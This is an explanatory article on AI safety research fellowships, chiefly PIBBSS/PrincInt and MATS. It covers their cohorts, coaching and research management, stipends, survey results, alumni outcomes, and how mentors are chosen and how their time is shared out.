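Alignment researchers often argue by analogy. In 2022, the systems that worried them most did not yet exist, so they compared those systems with things that did. Some, for instance, treated evolution as a training process that had produced humans with goals of their own. A good analogy requires detailed knowledge of both subjects, but few alignment researchers have time to become biologists, and biologists rarely have a professional reason to learn about alignment.

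The organisers called their answer "the PIBBSS bet". In their retrospective on the first cohort, they said they had hoped that insights would pass from the fellow's field to the mentor, and then to other alignment researchers. They also hoped that some fellows would go on to work on AI safety, that the two sides would stay in contact, and that the program would show whether this kind of research was worth supporting. They described the recruitment part as "hits-based", meaning that a few outstanding recruits could justify the whole program.

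Two fellows from 2023 show how varied the projects were. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, ran experiments on whether groups of language models might develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, worked on how to make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including risks too large to insure. Weil proposed combining punitive damages with strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless.

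Lutz's project depends on an analogy between ants and language models, and it could fail if the analogy is poor. Weil's project doesn't need an analogy, because tort law already applies to companies. Its success is good evidence that AI safety can use specialists from other fields, but it provides little evidence about whether studying natural intelligence helps people understand artificial intelligence.

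### What the first cohort taught the organisers

The 2022 program had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and three from biology. They spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, then 12 weeks on research, paid $3,000 a month. Most in-person contact happened at two retreats, one near Oxford and one near Prague, though fellows could also work from an office in Prague.

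The organisers judged that six to ten of the fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought the program had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

A project's success depended much on its subject. Just over half of the projects were about foundations, such as what makes something an agent or how complex systems adapt, and about half of those gained momentum. Philosophers and complexity scientists already ask similar questions in similar terms, so these fellows could start quickly. Projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment succeeded less reliably, and mentors were less enthusiastic about them afterward. An evolutionary biologist trying to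 explain something about deep learning first has to work out what in a neural network corresponds to what in evolution, and nobody had a good account of that. The fellows who made progress on these projects mostly already knew some machine learning. The organisers tried to teach it to the others but admitted they had not taught enough.

These results are some evidence against the bet. Outsiders did best on theory, which the organisers say affects safety mostly indirectly, and had the most trouble with the kind of system that companies were building. But only about five fellows worked on prosaic foundations, and the organisers and mentors judged the fellows' progress themselves.

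The organisers mainly regretted that fellows had published so little by the end of the summer. They thought this was partly because academic incentives often led fellows to aim for papers, which take longer than forum posts, and partly because some fellows had other professional commitments. When a reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to any of the research, an organiser replied that much of it was still unpublished. Some teams had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, some wanted to develop their ideas further, and some were checking whether publication could be hazardous.

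PIBBSS had also attracted few people from legal theory, political theory or institutional economics, despite the "social systems" in its name. Fellows with little research experience struggled more and needed more structure than the program gave them. The organisers decided to be more cautious about admitting people without graduate-level research experience, and to look more carefully at applicants' competing commitments.

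### More structure, and more experienced fellows

The second cohort, in 2023, had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. In *Retrospective* (2024), Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić describe several changes meant to get more research finished. Fellows now wrote reports at the start, middle and end, setting out their goal, their plan, how the work might reduce risk, and how it might fail. They worked remotely for the first half of the program, then spent six weeks together in Prague. At the end they presented their projects at a symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

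The organisers were much happier with the results. They thought more fellows had moved into AI risk research because of the program, and they gave the reports some of the credit for better output. But they had also chosen more experienced fellows, who averaged about three more years of research experience than in 2022 and were typically postdocs or near the end of a PhD. Such people would probably get more done in three months with or without the reports. Since PIBBSS changed the structure, the setting and the fellows together, nobody can tell from the results how much each change contributed.

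A few fellows in 2023 had no mentor. The organisers allowed this only if they were excited about the project and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone, and they thought it had worked well. Fellows with mentors also sometimes needed little guidance, and one mentor credited a project's success almost entirely to the fellow, "with very little effort from me in terms of guidance". Because the field is so short of mentors, this ability to work independently may be the best practical argument for recruiting experienced people.

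Applying ideas from one field to another remained difficult. One fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability, and that some might be of no use there. Learning which methods fail is useful, but it can't justify a program for long. Most projects also still concerned natural rather than social systems.

In 2024 PIBBSS moved the whole three-month fellowship to LISA, a shared AI safety office in London, and hired a program director. It also cut the closing retreat to save money, a decision it later regretted. Its list of that year's projects includes 12 people, among them a mathematics professor and a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. In its retrospective, PIBBSS says the fellows were more senior than in 2023, worked more with present-day AI systems and produced more work that was ready to publish. Matthew Clarke,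 for example, came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into "features" that people can try to interpret. Clarke found that these features don't occur independently, and that some appear together far more than others.

One mentor called an output from this cohort "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). That is impressive for someone with only three months in the field, but it is a modest result for PIBBSS to put at the top of its retrospective if the program's value is supposed to come from a few exceptional successes. Six of the eight mentors who rated their projects gave them at least 7 out of 10. The feedback also pointed to a need for a closer-knit cohort, more support after the fellowship and more technical help with experiments. The need for technical help suggests that PIBBSS still hadn't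 fully solved the problem it found in 2022.

### Affiliates

Three months is a short time to learn a new field and contribute to it. In January 2024 PIBBSS started supporting a few researchers for longer. It advertised affiliate posts that paid $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to 12. Affiliates pursued their own research agendas, wrote a report every quarter and usually had a call with staff every two weeks. PIBBSS expected them to understand AI risk well already, which ruled out most complete newcomers.

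PIBBSS said on a fundraising page that an additional affiliate would cost about $50,000 for six months, compared with $30,000 for a fellow for three months. It also said it paired senior theorists with experienced machine learning engineers. This seems a more realistic remedy than a few extra classes, since a professor can supply the theory while an engineer makes sure the experiments run properly.

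Adam Shai, a PIBBSS affiliate, is probably the best example of successful recruitment from another science. Shai had a PhD from Caltech and more than a decade of experience in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford. Shai and colleagues applied computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must keep track of in order to predict a process. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences generated by a hidden process. They found that its internal activity contained a map of what an ideal predictor would believe about that process. Shai later founded Simplex, a research organisation that develops this approach, and agreed to mentor fellows at MATS. However, Shai might have moved into AI safety without PIBBSS.

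Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at the University of Sussex with more than 125 journal articles on complex systems and related subjects, became an affiliate after attending a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. Until then, Rosas had seen only engineers "trying to brute-force bigger and faster models together" and vague talk about policy. Meeting people who were trying to understand deep learning rigorously won Rosas over, which a beginners' course probably would not have done.

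The affiliate program also changed PIBBSS's purpose. In spring 2024, PIBBSS had five affiliates and three full-time staff, and said it was moving away from general recruitment and training and toward research directions that its own staff found promising (PIBBSS, 2024). *Call for Collaboration*, a later advertisement for affiliates, went further by inviting people to join research programs on renormalization, a set of methods physicists use to work out which small details of a system still matter at larger scales. Affiliates would meet at least weekly with the program's leads, Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob. Researchers who join a program like this have less freedom than the first affiliates did, but they have colleagues who use the same concepts, which the fellows struggling with prosaic alignment in 2022 mostly lacked.

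### From PIBBSS to PrincInt

By January 2026 the organisation had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but kept the name PIBBSS for the fellowship. For the summer 2026 cohort in London, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing. It then announced its first winter fellowship, for about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, and promised them $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight (PIBBSS, 2026). The organisers work out a project with applicants during the interviews, so applicants don't need to propose one.

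PIBBSS's stipend of $3,000 a month is low for people with this much experience. MATS will pay its January 2027 cohort the equivalent of about $6,900 a month and provide housing. PIBBSS can probably still attract doctoral students, whose usual income may be similar to the stipend, but a professor or an established postdoc would have to give up more income to take part.

Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the fellowship in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. At PIBBSS's estimate of $30,000 per additional fellow, this would pay for 56 people, so the grants presumably also covered staff and offices, or more than one cohort. PIBBSS announced in its call for applicants that the fellowship was adding a track on cooperation among AI systems in 2025. AI Safety South Africa used PIBBSS's methods to build a separate fellowship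 on the same subject, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

PrincInt has added more routes for mathematicians. It is a partner in a three-month fellowship, described in Iliad's *Announcing*, for individual, mentored research in technical alignment in summer 2026. PrincInt and the Fields Institute in Toronto also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions on the mathematics of interpretability, paying C$70,000 to C$90,000 a year. These positions let people work on AI safety without leaving academia and give them time to write the papers they need for their careers. Other specialists who want to continue have fewer options. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* lists pay of $6,000 to $10,000 a month and no longer requires previous AI safety experience, but says the program is not actively taking new affiliates.

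### Trained outsiders or junior entrants

PIBBSS has to teach its fellows about AI risk, and often about machine learning, but it can assume that they know how to do research. Programs for juniors usually have fellows who know about AI risk and machine learning but have to learn how to do research. Both are hard to teach in three months. Since 2022, programming tools such as the one Kane used at MATS may have reduced how much researchers from other sciences need to learn, because a biologist can now get working code without being a good programmer. However, the biologist still needs some knowledge of neural networks to tell whether the experiment makes sense.

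Experienced academics can also bring other people into AI safety sooner than most recent graduates could. Yevgeny Liokumovich, the mathematics professor in the 2024 cohort, hoped to supervise students and postdocs on AI safety problems. Agustín Martínez Suñé, from the same cohort, began setting up an AI safety scholarship program for Argentina.

Another argument is that the field needs people who don't share its assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers, by working outside the institutions of traditional machine learning research, may be solving academia's problems while creating their own. PIBBSS similarly criticizes interpretability researchers for putting too little effort into ruling out spurious findings. A scientist trained in a stricter field might notice this problem sooner. But a newcomer may not know which objections the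 field has already answered, and some analogies that look deep turn out to be superficial.

Before the first cohort, one doubt about the program was whether people from such varied fields would commit to alignment long term. Some clearly changed direction. Jan Kirchner, a neuroscientist, moved into alignment through the program, later gave mentor feedback on a 2023 fellow's work and is now at Anthropic. Eleni Angelou, a 2023 fellow, was due to start another fellowship, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, in winter 2026. Daniel Herrmann, from the 2022 cohort, is now an assistant professor of philosophy and says the fellowship helped connect academic philosophy with AI safety research. Weil is still a law professor and also has a non-resident post at the Institute for Law & AI.

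PrincInt's totals are less informative. On its home page, PrincInt reports 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". Before the 2025 cohort, PIBBSS said it had supported around 50 fellows, and one more cohort of about 20 would bring the total close to 73. The figure looks like a count of nearly everyone who had finished the program. Many fellows already worked at universities when they applied, so working at one afterward doesn't show that the fellowship changed anything.

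If these people would otherwise never have worked on AI safety, recruiting even a few of them could be worth more than helping a larger number of junior researchers who were going to enter the field anyway. PIBBSS's record makes this plausible for people like Weil, whose expertise applies to AI more or less directly, and for physicists, mathematicians and computational neuroscientists, who already use much of the mathematics. The record is less encouraging for specialists who know no machine learning and have one summer to turn an analogy into a result about neural networks.

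## What MATS built around the mentor, 2022 to 2026

In 2023, a MATS mentor typically had one or two hours a week for each full-time fellow. MATS gradually built a program around those hours. It hired staff to help fellows make good use of their mentor's time, put on talks and discussion groups, provided housing and an office, set deadlines, and offered extra months to fellows whose projects needed longer. It also asked fellows and mentors what they thought of nearly every part of the program.

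### Confidential coaching

From winter 2022–23, fellows could book sessions with Scholar Support, a team of coaches who helped them plan their research, work more productively, think about careers and communicate with mentors. Mentors were not always the best people to give this help. Their opinions also helped decide who got an extension, and sometimes who got a grant, so a fellow who was stuck or miserable had good reason not to tell them. Coaches therefore did not share what fellows told them with mentors or anyone else who evaluated fellows. MATS also kept evaluation separate from the work of its community manager, who dealt with conflicts, anxiety and referrals to doctors.

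In summer 2023, 49 of the 60 fellows met with one of MATS's five coaches at least once, but ten fellows accounted for half of the coaching hours. MATS asked those who had used the coaching how large a grant they would have accepted in its place. The average answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. One fellow answered $40,000 and later confirmed the figure. More than half of those surveyed doubted that their mentor would have given them more time if they had asked, and about a third thought that a mentor with enough time could have provided little or none of the same help.

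Confidentiality had drawbacks, though. Coaches seldom met mentors, so they might not know what a mentor wanted from a project. Two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches, and nobody would notice a problem they shared. The sessions were also voluntary, so coaches mostly heard from fellows who had already decided they needed help.

### Research management

In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member in London hold compulsory weekly meetings with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow needed more computing power, and whether they had feedback for Perez, then summarised the answers in a weekly report. Perez said these notes gave "almost all of the value" of his own check-ins. MATS called this research management and made it the main form of support it gave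 the 63 fellows of winter 2023–24.

The new system partly gave up the old separation because research managers now told mentors about fellows' difficulties, though MATS had planned to ask fellows for consent. One mentor liked having a check on anything a fellow might not say directly, but some fellows would have wanted to keep those things private. Even so, one fellow said the main benefit was having someone safe to talk to about dilemmas and confusions. A research manager has to earn fellows' trust while also reporting to their mentors.

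A reader asked whether fellows should gradually take over the reports, since researchers need to learn how to keep a supervisor informed. MATS staff agreed the skill was important but were reluctant to spend much of a ten-week program on it. They thought it might be worth some time toward the end.

At the end of the winter, MATS surveyed 56 fellows and about 15 mentors on what research management had been worth to them:

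| | Median fellow | Median mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Grant they would have accepted instead | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Productive hours gained over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 10% |

These are guesses made after the fact, and they aren't very consistent with each other. Ten hours is only 2.5% of a fellow's ten weeks at 40 hours a week, so a fellow who accomplished 10% more must also have used the other hours better, or guessed inaccurately. As MATS pointed out, mentors may have named a higher price mainly because they earn more.

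Four hours is also a small saving for a mentor. The median fellow communicated with their mentor for two hours a week, so four hours would cover two more weeks with one fellow. But 57% of mentors said they probably wouldn't have spent the time to give the same help themselves. Their fellows would mostly have gone without that help, so the research manager did more for the fellows than for the shortage of mentor time.

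When MATS asked mentors what research managers could do better, 40% of those who had a research manager suggested more research experience. MATS said it would give this a lot of weight in hiring. Its research managers still come from varied backgrounds, some outside AI safety research. MATS lists, for example, a former data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and someone who spent 12 years studying users at Google.

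### Talks, discussions and a place to live

MATS wanted fellows to understand the field as well as their own project, but had trouble fitting this in. In summer 2023 it arranged four discussions of Alignment 201, a course by the organisation that became BlueDot Impact. About a quarter of fellows attended none, and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told fellows to give the course low priority. MATS also held 23 seminars that summer and concluded from the low attendance that this was too many.

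The following winter, MATS cut the seminars to 12 and replaced the course with seven weekly strategy discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce the risk. The median fellow went to four. More than half of the fellows still wanted fewer discussions, so MATS decided to make them opt-in for future fellows.

The low attendance may have been a sensible choice by people with a project to finish. Fellows in summer 2023 rated their understanding of the field's main research agendas an average of 1.75 points higher on a 10-point scale at the end of the program than at the start. Two fellows rated theirs a point lower at the end, and MATS suggested that they had rated themselves inconsistently or had discovered how much they didn't know. A former participant said that MATS had led them to concentrate on a few subjects and read less widely, so some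 fellows might really know less about the rest of the field afterward.

Living and working together gave fellows another way to hear about other people's research. In winter 2023–24 the program used the whole of Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, for housing and offices. MATS worried that fellows would never stop working, but 44 of the 56 who answered thought the balance was right. Eight thought they had worked too much and four too little. The median fellow left with five more professionals to ask for advice and five more potential collaborators. Remote fellows reported smaller increases.

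Housing and stipends come out of the same budget. The stipend cut that winter, from $40 an hour to $30, freed enough money for about 18 more fellows. In the alumni survey before the cut, 35% said they would have come without a stipend. MATS acknowledged that the survey could not include anyone who had stayed away because of the pay, and it knew of one person who later stayed away for that reason.

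### Research plans and final talks

Halfway through the program, fellows had to submit a research plan explaining how AI might cause harm, how their research would help prevent it, and what they would do next. Alumni graded the plans. In summer 2023 the average score was 74 out of 100, and fellows did better on the practical part than on the reasons for doing the work. Some fellows put little effort into the plan because they already had funding or weren't seeking an extension, and some mentors told them to work on their research instead.

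The plan was also meant to serve as a draft grant application. MATS held workshops on writing the plan, and a grantmaker from the Long-Term Future Fund explained how the fund made decisions. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, 69% of fellows did not feel confident that they could write a grant proposal. By the end, 82% felt confident. Of the 42 who applied to the fund for money to continue, 30 got it.

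MATS considered outside funding when choosing fellows for the extension, because it showed that someone else had judged the research good. That judgment was not wholly independent, since MATS had helped fellows prepare for that fund. It was still a stricter test than the ten-minute talk at the closing symposium, where the audience included other fellows and MATS staff and the average mark was 86 out of 100.

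### What fellows and mentors thought of it

In summer 2023, when MATS had 15 mentors, fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 8.9 out of 10 on average, and nobody answered below 6. They rated their mentors 8.0 on average, and 61% said at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. Many of the others gave more credit to the cohort and the researchers they met in Berkeley. Fellows who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organisation tended to attribute more of the value to their mentor, perhaps because they already had contacts in the field.

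MATS also tried to measure what fellows had learned. At the end of that summer, it asked them how much their technical skills had improved compared with the summer they would have had otherwise, and the average answer was 7.2 out of 10. Fellows had to guess how that other summer would have gone. In the winter, MATS asked fellows to rate themselves at the start and again at the end. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.53 points for technical skill and 1.35 for research taste, meaning the ability to choose and change direction well. This was a better design, but fellows were still rating themselves, and MATS had no similar group outside the program for comparison. Mentors rated fellows' skills only once, halfway through, so their ratings can't show improvement.

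For summer 2023, MATS reported that mentors gave 94% of fellows at least 7 out of 10 when asked how strongly they supported the fellow's research continuing. A reader objected that people generally regard 7 and 8 as neutral, so the result was closer to "6% of scholars failed" than to 94% succeeding. MATS itself used a measure that treats 7 and 8 as neutral, the net promoter score, which subtracts the share of people answering 6 or below from the share answering 9 or 10.

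MATS replied that it had defined the scale for mentors. A 5 meant the mentor was undecided, and a 10 meant they would be very disappointed if the research stopped. Mentors had given 46% of projects a 9 or 10. A critic then argued that people give generous scores however the scale is labelled. The critic accepted that 46% was a good result but felt the summary oversold it, and would have preferred a plain average, which was 8.1. The critic was partly persuaded when a mentor said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad giving higher scores unless they were obviously justified.

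The mentor's comment shows that a 7 did not have to mean indifference, but also how much the results depend on each mentor's scoring habits. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors the more concrete question of what each fellow would likely be able to achieve within a year if they wanted to. Of the 56 fellows assessed, mentors thought 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and nine could found a new research organisation. Unlike a score out of 10, these predictions can be checked against what the fellows went on to do.

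### The spring 2024 extension

MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants to the extension that ran from April to July 2024. The previous extension had 26 fellows. Just under half of the 36 worked at LISA in London, a few worked in Berkeley, and the rest were remote. Almost all had applied because they were just starting to make progress when the ten weeks ended and were far from publishable results.

MATS put on fewer events during the extension, and mentors were less involved. Fellows liked having the time to finish experiments and write papers, though some felt isolated. Fellows found research managers more helpful than in the main program, largely because they saw less of their mentors. But the managers sometimes missed things. One group spent weeks extending a former fellow's research before anyone put them in touch with that fellow, who could have saved them much of that time. Nobody dropped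 out, and about equal numbers of fellows had done less than they hoped, as much as they hoped, and more.

About 75% of fellows published their results in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers. The share who got a paper into a conference is less clear. In its summary, MATS puts it at 57% of those who published, or about 43% of all fellows, but it later says that 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper. Either figure is well below the 77% of winter fellows who mentors thought could publish at a top conference, even though the fellows counted here had stayed on to finish their research.

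MATS followed up about five months after the extension, in December 2024, and 18 people responded. Eleven were working full time on AI safety and four were doing some work related to it. By occupation, six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, and three had no paid position. One had co-founded Decode Research, a safety organisation. Each respondent accounts for almost six percentage points, and fellows who were doing well may have been more willing to respond.

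Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did. One person had taken a technical job outside safety at such a company. About ten months earlier, mentors had predicted that 41% of the winter fellows could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the mentors, because fellows who found jobs immediately had less reason to take an extension. But mentors may also have been judging whether a fellow was good enough, though the number of vacancies mattered just as much. Fellows worried about the competition and job advertisements asking for three to five years of engineering experience. Some also had trouble getting visas for jobs in the US.

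MATS described the unemployment as a partial failure to prepare fellows for leaving the program. It proposed more career coaching, earlier attention to fellows who might struggle, and backup plans for those whose first choice didn't work out.

### The program in 2026

MATS still offered a four-month extension to the winter 2024–25 cohort, but from summer 2025 it offered selected fellows 6 to 12 months. Each extension place now comes with funding. MATS selects applicants using the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work during the main program. Reviewers and fellows don't know each other's identities. About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension. The blind review should reduce favouritism, but fellows still need the mentor's support, so they still have a reason to hide problems from the mentor.

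In 2026 MATS also added an autumn cohort and went from two cohorts a year to three. Someone who takes a 12-month extension will now overlap with about three later cohorts. The autumn fellows received $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, according to MATS. Pay has since risen:

| Cohort | Length | Stipend per month | Computing budget per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $5,000 | $4,000 |
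| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 for technical projects and $8,000 for others |
| Summer 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 | $8,000 |

The table counts 12 weeks as three months. MATS will pay $7,680 a month for the extension after the winter 2027 program. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17, according to MATS. A fellow's computing budget was smaller than their stipend in summer 2026 but has been larger since then.

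MATS added two tracks, or broad subject areas, in autumn 2026. One is for people who want to start organisations or otherwise help the field grow, and the other is for biosecurity. In one biosecurity stream, fellows study protective equipment and shelters against engineered pathogens. In another, they model how the value of different pandemic defences changes if AI makes biological attacks easier. The older tracks are empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, and systems security. MATS took up biological risk two years after ERA had dropped it as a general subject, but MATS emphasises how AI changes the danger.

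### The MATS Residency

The MATS Residency is a separate program for experienced researchers, due to start in early 2027. MATS will take up to 30 residents a year for 6 to 24 months and pay them $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Even the lowest salary is at least one and a half times the annualized extension stipend. Residents pursue their own research agendas from offices in London, Berkeley or Washington, DC, with no fixed limit on computing. For the first intake, MATS planned to interview shortlisted applicants in the first week of December 2026 and choose residents by the end of the month.

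Applicants choose one of three tracks. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes Bridge as a way into AI safety for people with expertise in other fields, such as professors, cybersecurity specialists and diplomats. Anchor offers one or two years as a staff researcher to people who already know the field and want to work on long projects without becoming managers. Incubation is for founders of new research agendas, who may also want to start an organisation. Incubation applicants must submit a 90-day plan that specifies what would make them stop or change course.

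Bridge is also open to MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier lab, and it includes help with finding jobs. The track would have suited some of the people who had no work in December 2024, but only those with enough research experience, because MATS doesn't intend it for people who are new to research.

Residents have advisors instead of mentors. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* calls these advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight", and residents decide when to consult them between reviews. But the advisors also have a say in whether a resident's support continues. After each block of research, usually 12 weeks, residents submit evidence of their progress to a panel of advisors and Residency staff, according to MATS's *How it works*.

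The same staff help residents with their research and decide what support they need. MATS had kept these roles apart for its early fellows, who were afraid of looking weak to the people judging them. Experienced researchers may worry less, and the panel looks at finished work as well as written updates. But a resident whose project is going badly will again have a reason to hide it from the people who could help.

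## Why mentors take part and how their time is shared out

Most mentors have a full-time job elsewhere. According to MATS, more than 100 mentors had worked with over 500 fellows by January 2026. The mentors came from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and RAND, and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 100 mentors and 120 fellows for that cohort alone.

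SPAR recruits mentors from a wider group. Senior graduate students, postdocs, professors and technical staff at AI companies can propose any AI safety project, while junior graduate students and MATS fellows must stay close to their own research. SPAR's call for mentors for autumn 2025 did not require mentoring experience. For spring 2026, SPAR listed a project by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to look inside models for signs of deception or power-seeking. It also listed one by Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, to study how other industries' regulations might inform the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

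SPAR tells mentors that neither they nor their mentees are paid, though it pays for computing on some projects. MATS is less explicit, but in its account of how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25, it thanked the people who had "volunteered to give their time", which suggests that it did not pay most of them. When raising money, MATS has said that mentors gain research assistants, future hires and new criticisms of their ideas. Mentors may still earn their ordinary salary while they advise fellows. If so, Anthropic and the other employers support independent fellowships by giving up some of their researchers' time.

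### What mentors want and what they get

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors why they had taken part and how they had benefited. The benefits they named most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Slightly more mentors said they had helped newcomers and gained mentoring experience than had expected to, but far fewer had advanced their own research agenda than had hoped to. MATS thought first-time mentors, who made up 16 of the 23 that winter, had expected too much of a ten-week program.

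One mentor estimated that the program had sped up their development as a supervisor by three to six months. They planned to take two or three interns the next summer, and thought that without the program they might have had the confidence to take only one or two. They thought this experience mattered more than the research their fellows had produced. If other mentors responded the same way, fellowships would slowly increase the number of people able to supervise, whom the field is short of. However, this is one person's guess, and although mentors estimated that they had become 18% better at mentoring on average, that figure is hard to interpret.

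Other mentors did get research they valued. One credited an earlier cohort with a line of work on steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. Another said a project on benchmarks for interpretability would not have happened without the program. An earlier cohort also led to someone being hired to work on the research agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist.

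One mentor gave a more modest answer, saying they thought two fewer people would have had the chance to try research if they had not taken part. The two who missed out might not have been this mentor's own fellows, since at least one of those fellows probably had an offer from another mentor.

On average, mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10, compared with 9.2 for fellows. The lower rating from mentors makes sense, since fellows get the stipend and the training while mentors give up some of their working time.

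### What mentoring costs

Of the mentors who answered, 95% said that taking another fellow would have meant less progress on their own projects, and 20% said it would have meant less time for their other fellows. Without MATS, 74% said they would have put the time into projects they were already pursuing, and 26% said they would have spent some of it on projects they had no time for during the program. So few mentors answered that each one accounts for about five percentage points.

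Without MATS, some mentors would have gone to another program, such as the Astra Fellowship, which Constellation, a shared AI safety office in Berkeley, was running that same winter. For mentors who would have taught at Astra, MATS changed who received their mentoring but did not increase the total amount.

Mentors also have to choose their fellows. One mentor who was friends with an applicant scored all the applicants on a spreadsheet to avoid favouritism, but found that this took a lot of time for little benefit. MATS wanted to test applicants' programming before mentors reviewed their applications. But one winter it could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application first to decide who should be tested.

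Mentoring work is divided unevenly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, roughly a tenth of everyone the program has supported. In the stream description for summer 2026, Nanda jokes about having spent "far too much time" on mentoring and welcomes more applicants.

### How many hours a cohort needs

An older advertisement by MATS told applicants to expect one to two hours a week with their mentor. Suppose that each of the 120 fellows in summer 2026 received 1.5 hours a week for 10 weeks:

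120 × 1.5 × 10 = 1,800 hours

At 40 hours a week, these 1,800 mentor hours equal 45 weeks, or about one full-time year of senior work. Divided among 100 mentors, they come to 18 hours each, less than half a working week. Over the same 10 weeks, the fellows would spend 48,000 hours on research, or about 27 hours for every hour from a mentor.

The result depends heavily on how much time fellows get beyond the promised hour a week. In winter 2023–24 the average was three hours and the median was two, which means a few fellows received far more than the rest.

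| Time per fellow per week | Length | Mentor hours for 120 fellows | Full-time years (1,800 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 weeks | 1,440 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 hours | 10 weeks | 1,800 | 1.0 |
| 2 hours | 12 weeks | 2,880 | 1.6 |
| 3 hours | 12 weeks | 4,320 | 2.4 |

The higher figures probably count some hours more than once. If three fellows attend the same one-hour meeting, each gets an hour of mentoring, but the mentor spends only one hour. Other factors could make the figures too low. None of the figures include the time mentors spend choosing fellows, and some projects have two or more mentors at the same meeting.

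They also leave out the extension. If 90 of the 120 fellows continued for six months and received only half an hour of mentoring a week, their mentors would spend another 1,170 hours.

How a mentor arranges meetings greatly affects how much time mentoring takes. Arthur Conmy, a colleague of Nanda's, schedules one hour a week with the whole group and meets fellows individually when something comes up. In a stream on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and when people can trust them, the default is an hour a week with each fellow plus two hours with the group. With three fellows, Conmy's plan would take one scheduled hour a week, compared with five in the agent foundations stream.

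Organisations can also spread mentoring among their staff. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and quite often two or three. They are also likely to spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about those researchers' work. Research managers save mentors a few more hours.

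### How MATS chooses mentors

Until 2024, MATS's executive team chose the mentors. It considered how much a candidate's research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of the research, and whether it might open up a new approach. The team also considered the candidate's experience and what they would do without MATS. A mentor who could already recruit easily through a university or employer might gain little from the program.

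The team had to judge mentors together, because a research agenda might add little if it resembled another mentor's and might be worth more alongside one that complemented it. MATS was also large enough to affect the whole field, with about 60 fellows when, by its own count, AI safety had about 500 technical researchers.

For winter 2024–25, MATS asked outside advisors to rate the candidates. It listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and used the 12 who were available. They worked at nonprofits, policy think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of AI companies.

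Eighty-seven people applied to mentor at MATS. They described their field, their research and mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise and how many fellows they expected to take. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had about 80 places.

Advisors mostly rated candidates in fields they knew. The median candidate had four reviews, and all but one, who had applied late, had at least three. MATS then averaged the ratings, accounting for the advisors' confidence and conflicts of interest. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone who scored 7 out of 10 or higher. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors might share certain biases. In neglected fields, it paid special attention to specialists' opinions.

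MATS then decided how many fellows each mentor could have, based on the advisors' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and former fellows. A strong mentor could receive several fellows before a weaker one received any. In winter 2023–24, for example, MATS was willing to give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a less experienced mentor a first. But it recognised that an eighth fellow might gain less from an experienced mentor than a first fellow would from a new one.

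MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". MATS picks the advisors, the advisors pick the mentors, the mentors pick the fellows, and the fellows often pick their own projects. MATS staff oversee each step but don't have to be experts in every subject.

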